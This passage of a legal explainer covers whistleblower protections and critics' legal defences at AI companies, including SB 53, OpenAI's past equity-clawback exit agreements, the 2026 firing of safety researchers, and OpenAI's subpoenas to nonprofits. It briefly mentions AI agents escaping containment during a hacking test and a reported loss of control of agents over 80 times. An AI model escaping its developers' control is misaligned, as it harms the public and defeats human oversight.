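The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 fills part of that gap by protecting employees of listed companies who report shareholder fraud internally. Anthropic's employees gained this protection when the company listed its shares, but OpenAI's generally won't have it until OpenAI lists. An employee has 180 days to file a retaliation complaint with the Department of Labor.

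Employees who go to the press have very little protection. The First Amendment restrains the government, so it does not stop a private employer from firing someone for what they say. OpenAI's policy lists leaks to the media as misconduct, and an employee who hands over internal documents also risks a lawsuit.

Some employees have spoken publicly without revealing secrets. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about the race to build more powerful models. Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development, and guessed that this was 8–10% of staff at leading laboratories (quoted in TheZvi, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). California forbids employers to control their employees' political activity by threatening dismissal, which might protect people who sign such a petition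 but would not protect someone who attached confidential test results.

Outside safety groups are in a similar position to journalists. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, may understand a technical warning better than any official would, but it is not a public authority. An employee needs the company's permission to share confidential information with such a group.

### Contracts that keep staff quiet

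A company can discourage disclosures with several legal tools. A confidentiality agreement bars an employee from sharing internal information. A non-disparagement agreement bars criticism of the company, even when the criticism relies only on public facts. A company can also sue an employee for disclosing trade secrets, meaning valuable information that it takes reasonable steps to keep secret, even if the employee never signed a contract. A threat to take away equity can be more effective than a lawsuit because the company can carry it out without going to court.

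OpenAI combined several of these tools until 2024. In May of that year, Vox reported that the company asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and barred them from revealing that the promise existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the company units they had already earned as pay. OpenAI also controlled the sales at which former employees could sell those units, so it could hurt them financially without cancelling the units.

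Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign even though he expected to lose about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. Altman said he had not known about the equity terms and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and had his signature. Within days, OpenAI promised not to cancel vested units and released most former employees from their agreements to stay silent, and Kokotajlo kept his equity.

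The dispute continued after the company withdrew those terms. In June, current and former staff asked AI companies to let employees voice concerns internally and publicly without retaliation, according to The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024). In July, anonymous whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements could penalise workers who spoke to federal regulators and required them to give up their right to whistleblower awards (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*). OpenAI denied ever trying to bar reports to regulators. A few months later it published its first policy on raising concerns, which Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised for giving few details about how the company would protect anyone who used it.

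Companies have good reasons to keep some safety information secret. A detailed account of a flaw in a test environment could help an attacker exploit it, and a published test result could show someone how to get help with a weapon. Anthropic has agreed to give METR's staff access much like an employee's, but has excluded model architectures (the designs of its systems) because of the risk of leaks. These reasons justify limiting who receives technical details, but they are a poor justification for making former employees promise never to criticise the company.

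### Limits on those contracts

SEC Rule 21F-17, in force since 2011, forbids anyone to impede a person from telling the SEC about a possible breach of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also covers private companies such as Monolith Resources, an energy company that paid $225,000 in 2023 because its exit agreements made employees give up whistleblower awards. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI did something similar. But the rule protects only communication with the SEC, and a warning about a dangerous model concerns securities law only if the company may have deceived investors.

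The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives employees immunity under federal and state trade-secret law when they reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This makes it fairly safe to consult a lawyer before doing anything else. The immunity doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators, and it may not cover a report about a danger that breaks no law.

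US labour law gives most non-managers the right to act together over their working conditions, whether or not they have a union. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces this right, held that an employer may not even offer a severance agreement with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. A later board can reverse that decision.

The board also distinguishes between the safety of staff and the safety of others. In 2004 it ruled against two nurses who had reported excessive heat in a nursing home to the state, because they had acted for the residents rather than for themselves and their colleagues. An AI researcher worried about harm to people outside the company could lose for the same reason. Researchers who protest together against a rule that punishes them for speaking up would have a better claim, since the rule is one of their working conditions.

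Courts can refuse to enforce a contract that hides wrongdoing. In *Fomby-Denson v. Department of the Army* (2001), a federal appeals court held that a settlement could not lawfully stop one side from reporting the other's suspected crime to the authorities. However, courts have less sympathy for employees who copy far more files than they need. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics* (2011), an employee copied about 11 gigabytes of files while preparing a fraud case on the government's behalf. Her former employer won its claim that she had broken her confidentiality agreement, because she could not justify taking so much. An employee at an AI company can expect the same treatment for downloading a whole folder of test results when two emails would be enough evidence.

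### SB 53's whistleblower rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, adds protection for some warnings about dangers that break no law. It applies to frontier developers, companies that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. Its whistleblower sections are part of the Labor Code, so they protect only people whose employment falls under California law.

According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, every employee who reports a breach of SB 53 is protected, but only “covered employees” are protected when they report a danger that doesn't involve a legal violation. These are employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, a definition the institute considers ambiguous. A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities would probably qualify, while a salesperson who overheard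 the results would not. Contractors do not qualify unless a court would treat them as employees.

The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines this as a risk that the company's model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A fall in share value does not count as property damage.

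The law lists the people who may receive the report as the attorney general, federal authorities, anyone with authority over the employee, and another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. A developer may not punish someone for such a report or use a contract to prevent it. The law does not list journalists, outside evaluators or the general public.

Large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) must give covered employees a way to report anonymously. The company must update anyone who reports every month on its investigation and response, and must give its officers and directors summaries every quarter (Greenberg Traurig, *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, 2025). If a report accuses a particular director or officer, the company must keep it from that person. The quarterly summaries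 matter in an oversight claim because they make it harder for directors to say that nobody told them about a danger.

**Remedies.** Employees can sue, seek a quick court order against retaliation, and recover lawyers' fees if they win. The employee must first show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the law for lacking a proper set of remedies and a time limit for suing. The company's heavy burden of proof partly makes up for this, since employees can rarely prove an employer's motive directly.

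### Federal and European protection

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give similar protection across the United States. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it with bipartisan support in May 2025. It would cover contractors as well as employees and protect reports of a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even if that failure broke no law. Unlike SB 53, it would not require the danger to threaten 50 people or $1 billion of property.

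The bill was still in a Senate committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. A broader draft bill from Representative Jay Obernolte also includes a section against retaliation (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). If Congress overrode state AI laws at the same time, employees in California could gain federal protection but lose SB 53's.

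European protection depends more on a suspected breach of law. From 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends the 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the act. Once an employee shows that they made a protected report and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that the report was not the reason. The European Commission's AI Office also accepts anonymous reports through an online tool.

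The directive can also protect someone who goes to the press. According to the European appendix to OpenAI's policy, this may apply if the employee has already reported the problem and no proper action followed in time, if they reasonably believe the danger to the public is imminent or obvious, or if reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or the destruction of evidence. An OpenAI engineer in Dublin could therefore have legal protection for a disclosure that could get a colleague in San Francisco fired.

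### An unsafe test that breaks no clear law

Suppose an engineer at OpenAI in San Francisco finds that AI agents in a planned hacking test could reach the internet through a server that supplies software packages. The engineer's manager wants to run the test before fixing this. No law clearly forbids the test.

| Recipient | Protection if the engineer works on containing agents | Protection if the engineer works on an unrelated product |
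|---|---|---|
| A manager or the Compliance team | SB 53, if the danger could be catastrophic; otherwise mainly OpenAI's policy | Mainly OpenAI's policy |
| California's attorney general | SB 53, on the same condition; OpenAI's policy also bars retaliation | OpenAI's policy, and Section 1102.5 if the engineer suspects a violation |
| The SEC | Federal law, if OpenAI may have misled investors | The same |
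| METR or another outside group | None, unless OpenAI has authorised the contact | The same |
| A journalist | Almost none | The same |

The engineer who works on containment still has to describe a large enough danger. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so fear of another incident of that size would probably not meet SB 53's definition. The engineer could make a stronger case by explaining that the agents are skilled at hacking, that OpenAI has turned off their safeguards, and that they could reach a hospital or a bank. The law concerns foreseeable risk, so employees can raise a concern before any damage happens.

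Both engineers should also compare the test with the safety framework that OpenAI published under SB 53. If OpenAI promised in the framework to isolate such tests, running this one could break the law. That would protect any employee who reported it, whatever their job, and make the trade-secret immunity easier to claim.

The safest order is to consult a lawyer first, then report the flaw in writing through the company's channel, and then go to the attorney general if the company does not respond in time. The employee does not have to report internally first, and should not wait if the test is about to start. In a letter to the attorney general, the employee can explain how the agents might escape and whom they could harm without including the model's design.

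### Retaliation claims in 2025 and 2026

Devin Kim, an early engineer at xAI, sued the company and SpaceX in June 2026. He claims that xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba dismissed him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to company leaders on safety. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*, Kim says he had repeatedly warned that neglecting safety would almost certainly lead the company to break the law. The companies did not immediately comment.

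Kim cannot rely on SB 53's whistleblower rules because they took effect after he lost his job. He has to use older California law, which requires him to connect his warnings to suspected lawbreaking. According to Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?*, Kim also alleges that Ba misrepresented figures to avoid an audit required in the EU. That may be one of his most serious accusations, but it may help him less than the others because Section 1102.5 covers violations of US federal, state and local law.

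On 1 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed the researchers Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni for mishandling sensitive information. All three had worked on safety, and all had publicly expressed alarm about AI in the weeks before.

The company had been investigating a leak about the design of its Astra model. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had used disappearing messages on Signal, a private messaging app, to communicate with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the nonprofit Redwood Research. METR had hired Greenblatt to help investigate the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR. Balesni said the company had authorised him to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt.

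The researchers deny giving any outsider confidential information, and Greenblatt denies leaking to the press. OpenAI says it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said it had found a breach beyond what the researchers described in their open letter, but did not specify it. It told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. The company later said the access itself was not the problem.

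The public evidence is not enough to decide who is right. OpenAI's policy lists using unauthorised communication channels as misconduct, so the company could cite that rule regardless of what the messages contained. Disappearing messages also destroyed records that might have cleared the researchers. But OpenAI's refusal to explain the breach makes it hard for remaining staff to know what they must avoid. Korbak said colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise concerns.

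If the three sued under SB 53, their warnings inside OpenAI would help them more than their contact with Greenblatt. They had objected to new model designs that could make AI systems harder to understand or control. They would have to show that these warnings described a catastrophic risk and contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway for how they handled information.

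Twenty House Democrats asked Altman on 29 October to promise not to fire staff who share safety information, according to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026). They also asked what the three dismissed employees had shared and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. Unlike a subpoena, a letter from members of Congress cannot compel an answer.

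In their open letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. Employees of any AI company who work with an outside evaluator should get written permission that names the people, the subjects and the messaging service they may use.

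## Criticising a company from outside

Campaign groups, researchers and journalists can criticise an AI company's safety decisions without owning shares or persuading an official to act. They cannot force the company to change its decisions, and it may respond by demanding their documents for a lawsuit they are not part of, suing them for defamation, or reporting them to a regulator. US law gives critics good defences, but they need a lawyer to use most of them.

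### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

While defending itself against Musk's lawsuit in 2025, OpenAI sent subpoenas to at least seven nonprofits, most of them critics of its restructuring. A party to a lawsuit can send a subpoena to any outsider who may hold evidence, and a court can enforce it. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) lists The Midas Project, Encode, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI), the Future of Life Institute, the San Francisco Foundation, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and Ekō.

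Some of these groups were tiny. The Midas Project, which co-published a critical report called *The OpenAI Files*, had one employee, Tyler Johnston, and had taken in less than $75,000 the year before. Encode had three full-time staff and was campaigning for SB 53. In August, while California was debating that bill, a sheriff's deputy served a subpoena on Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, at home during dinner.

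OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later published the nine requests from one of the Encode subpoenas, and thezvi reproduced them in *OpenAI #15*. The table groups the requests by subject.

| Documents OpenAI wanted | Limited to Musk, Meta or named associates? | Encode's best objection |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's role in founding Encode, and any money from him | Yes | OpenAI could get these from Musk |
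| Coordination or messages with Musk, Meta, Mark Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Yes | It covers messages between two nonprofits that have nothing to do with Musk |
| Musk's involvement in an open letter to OpenAI | Yes | OpenAI could get these from Musk |
| All of Encode's funders, with amounts and dates | No | It exposes donors with no link to the case |
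| Everything about OpenAI's governance or structure | No | OpenAI has its own records, so this mainly reveals Encode's strategy |
| Everything about SB 53 or its effect on OpenAI | No | Musk's lawsuit was not about SB 53 |
| Any bid to buy OpenAI, including the one in February 2025 | No | A small policy group is an unlikely source |

OpenAI made similar demands of the others. It asked Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology about two more California bills, one on AI safety and one that might have blocked OpenAI's restructuring. In *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*, Landymore reports that Johnston said the company wanted to know about every former employee his group had spoken to. *The OpenAI Files* drew on confidential conversations with former employees, so full compliance would have given OpenAI their names.

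### A litigant's evidence and a critic's privacy

Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with the company's competitors. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments and, Kwon said, had not fully disclosed its funding. OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary likewise said the aim was to find out who funded the groups and whether those backers held stakes in rival companies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

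OpenAI had a legitimate claim to some of this evidence. In April 2025 it filed counterclaims accusing Musk of making it "his project to take down OpenAI" (OpenAI, 2025). In August Judge Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Musk had to face claims over his press statements, social media posts, legal claims and an allegedly sham takeover bid, according to NDTV's *Musk's Lawyers Ask US Judge To Block OpenAI*. Musk's side had said that documents about the bid were lacking because the bidders mostly talked instead of writing. If Musk had also been secretly paying for a campaign against OpenAI, the groups he paid would have been an obvious place to look for evidence of it.

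This justifies the requests about Musk's money and messages. Even thezvi, who is scathing about the subpoenas, found no fault with the one about Musk's donations, and Johnston said he would gladly have told OpenAI that Musk did not fund him. But it does not explain why OpenAI needed every document about SB 53. Kwon replied that asking for "all" documents is standard, and that lawyers for the two sides then negotiate the request down. That is true of large lawsuits, but for a group with one employee the negotiation is a serious expense.

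Encode objected in writing and handed over nothing, explaining that Musk did not fund it. In *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025), Calvin says that OpenAI never answered the objection. Kwon said that Calvin's lawyer had denied having some of the material and refused to respond to other requests, and that the period for gathering evidence had ended. The dispute therefore ended without a ruling on whether OpenAI's requests were proper.

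A magistrate judge had let OpenAI seek evidence about Musk's bid, but said in August 2025 that the court was reconsidering after "having seen the scope" of what the company wanted. On 29 August the judge ruled that further requests about the $97.4 billion offer and any role Meta had played in it had to wait, according to *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025). The order supports the critics' complaint that OpenAI asked for too much, though it did not decide their own objections.

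Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston avoided producing everything OpenAI had asked for, but every insurer he then approached for legal insurance turned him down. At least one said it was because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. James Grimmelmann, a Cornell law professor, told Field that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees.

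The critics continued to speak out, and SB 53 became law. Calvin did wait until the governor had signed the bill before speaking publicly about the full subpoena, because he did not want the dispute to distract from the legislation. The subpoenas also drew public criticism of OpenAI, including from its head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, who wrote that "this doesn't seem great". It is harder to know how many other groups or former employees decided to stay quiet, because people rarely disclose such decisions.

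### Objecting to a subpoena

Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs subpoenas in federal lawsuits. Someone who receives one for documents can respond in these steps:

1. Keep every relevant document, including private messages. Deleting them can bring penalties even if the subpoena was improper.
2. Send written objections within 14 days, or by the date for producing the documents if that comes sooner. The recipient then does not have to produce the disputed documents unless a judge orders it.
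3. Offer something narrower. Johnston, for example, could have offered a sworn statement that his group had never received money from Musk.
4. Wait for the company to ask a judge to enforce the subpoena, or ask a judge to cancel it (a motion to quash). The request normally goes to a federal court near the recipient, so an Oklahoma resident would not have to start in California.
5. Ask the judge to make the company pay. An order to produce documents must protect an outsider from significant expense.

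Shifting the cost of complying with a subpoena can matter a great deal to a small group. In *Legal Voice v. Stormans* (2013), an advocacy group had spent $20,000 complying with a subpoena in a lawsuit over pharmacies. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that this expense was significant and that the party that issued the subpoena had to pay enough of it to make the remainder insignificant. The rule does not guarantee that a group will recover its legal fees for fighting a subpoena.

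Ignoring a subpoena is the worst response, because the recipient may lose the right to object and a judge can hold them in contempt. Written objections are not enough to excuse the recipient from testifying, which they can avoid only with a judge's order or the company's agreement.

### The privilege for internal communications

The First Amendment gives groups a further ground for objecting, which lawyers call the associational privilege. It comes from *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), in which the Supreme Court refused to let Alabama obtain the civil rights organisation's membership lists because exposed members had lost jobs and faced violence.

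*Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010) applied the First Amendment privilege for a group's internal communications to a lawsuit between private parties. Opponents of California's ban on same-sex marriage wanted the internal messages of the campaign that had passed it. The Ninth Circuit set a two-stage test. The group must first show that disclosure would probably discourage people from joining it or speaking freely within it. The other side must then show that the information is highly relevant, that its request is carefully tailored, and that it cannot get the information elsewhere.

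Encode could have met the first stage with sworn statements from donors or allies who would withdraw if OpenAI learned their names. OpenAI would then have found it very hard to justify requesting Encode's internal strategy on SB 53, because that strategy had little to do with Musk's claims.

The privilege is much weaker for a critic who did coordinate with Musk. *Perry* protects private discussions among the people who shape a campaign's strategy, so it may not cover messages to an outside litigant, and it gives little protection to emails with legislators or former employees. Messages to Musk would also be highly relevant to OpenAI's claims. A group that plans to help someone else's lawsuit should assume the other side may read its messages.

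A separate privilege may protect the former employees. Federal courts in California recognise a qualified right to keep sources confidential, and in *Shoen v. Shoen* (1993) the Ninth Circuit extended it to an investigative book author. The test is whether the person gathered the information to publish it. A watchdog preparing a report could more easily argue that it meets this test than a lobbying group.

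State officials can also subpoena critics. In October 2026, a court blocked a subpoena that West Virginia's attorney general had sent to environmental groups, according to Reason's *Court Blocks W. Va. AG's Subpoena to Environmentalist Nonprofits* (2026).

### Defamation and actual malice

A company that sues for defamation must prove that the critic made a false statement of fact that harmed its reputation. Calling a launch reckless is usually an opinion, which the law protects, but saying that managers hid a failed test is a factual claim that a court can check.

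A company like OpenAI, which takes part in public debate about AI safety, would almost certainly count as a public figure on that subject. In a defamation suit, it would therefore have to prove actual malice, the standard from *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), by clear and convincing evidence. Actual malice means that the critic published the statement knowing it was false or seriously doubting its truth, whether or not they acted out of spite.

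Suppose a blogger misunderstands OpenAI's admission that it lost control of agents more than 80 times, and writes that the agents attacked 80 outside companies. The statement is false, but an honest misreading is not actual malice. OpenAI would have a better case if it had sent the blogger a correction and the blogger had repeated the claim without checking it. Quoting the state's complaint accurately would be safer, since California law protects fair reports of court proceedings.

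The actual malice standard covers statements about only some people at a company. A junior engineer whom a report blames for an accident is probably a private person, who usually has to prove only that the critic was careless. Actual malice also depends on what the critic was thinking, so a plaintiff whose case reaches discovery can demand drafts and notes. Even a critic who eventually wins may spend years defending the lawsuit.

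### Ending a suit early with an anti-SLAPP motion

A strategic lawsuit against public participation (SLAPP) is a weak suit that someone files mainly to burden a critic. California's anti-SLAPP law lets the critic ask a judge to strike such claims near the start, normally within 60 days of receiving the complaint. The judge decides in two stages:

1. The critic shows that the claim arises from protected speech or petitioning, such as a public report about AI safety.
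2. The company shows that it has a legally sound claim and enough evidence to win if a jury believed that evidence.

The motion pauses the gathering of evidence, although a judge can allow specific requests for a good reason. The pause makes the actual-malice standard far more useful to the critic, because the company must produce evidence of what the critic knew before it has seen the critic's files. A critic who wins the motion also recovers legal fees, while a company that defeats it recovers fees only if the motion was frivolous or meant purely to cause delay.

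The motion targets claims in a lawsuit, so it would not have helped Encode or The Midas Project against a subpoena. Companies can also use the law when sued over their public statements. But the law exempts enforcement suits by the attorney general, so OpenAI cannot use it to end California's case over the attack on Hugging Face.

### Weaker protection in federal court and other states

A company based in California can often sue a critic from another state in federal court if it claims more than $75,000. California's anti-SLAPP law has lost much of its force there. The law freezes evidence-gathering when a critic files a motion to strike the suit, but federal judges in California generally allow evidence-gathering if the motion disputes the facts, so the critic may lose that protection.

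In October 2025 the Ninth Circuit also removed the critic's right to an immediate appeal, holding in *Gopher Media LLC v. Melone* that a defendant who loses an anti-SLAPP motion must generally wait until the case ends to appeal. The ruling was unanimous, but the judges left open whether California's anti-SLAPP law should apply in federal court at all (Turner, Laidman and colleagues, 2025, *Ninth Circuit Removes Right to Immediate Appeal*). Some of them thought it should not, and described legal fees as "all that really remains" of it there, as Bloomberg Government's *Ninth Circuit Takes Sting Out of California Anti-SLAPP Law Again* reports. California's state courts still allow an immediate appeal, so the law firm Saul Ewing expects more disputes over moving cases back to them.

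About a dozen states have no anti-SLAPP law. Texas has one, but the federal appeals court that covers Texas has refused to apply it in federal cases since 2019.

X, the social network that now belongs to SpaceX, sued two nonprofits whose reports about harmful content on X had worried advertisers. The two cases show how much the choice of court can matter. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in San Francisco, mainly over how the group had collected data. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, applying the anti-SLAPP law to the state claims and concluding that X was punishing the group for its speech. X appealed.

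X sued the other group, Media Matters, in federal court in Texas, and the judge let the case proceed. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Media Matters had incurred roughly $15 million in legal fees over about 20 months in this and related disputes. X based neither suit on an ordinary defamation claim, so a critic also has reason to check a website's terms of use before collecting data from it.

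### Complaints about lobbying or tax status

A company can also report a critic to a regulator, which costs much less than suing. The Decoder reports that Encode, CANI and other small groups faced complaints from OpenAI as well as subpoenas. In California, anyone can ask the Fair Political Practices Commission to investigate undisclosed lobbying, which can carry a penalty of up to $5,000 per violation. Anyone can also ask the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to examine a charity's tax-exempt status.

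These complaints are sometimes justified, since the public has an interest in knowing who pays for lobbying. They can also occupy a small group for months even if the regulator finds nothing wrong. The associational privilege helps less here, because lobbying laws can require some disclosure.

A charity can reduce the risk by choosing the IRS's spending test, which replaces a vague ban on "substantial" lobbying with a fixed limit. The limit is 20% of the first $500,000 a charity spends on its mission each year, and a lower share of anything above that. A group that spent $75,000 could spend $15,000 of that on lobbying. General research on AI safety usually does not count towards the limit, but asking legislators to vote for a bill like SB 53 does, so the group should record staff time on each separately.
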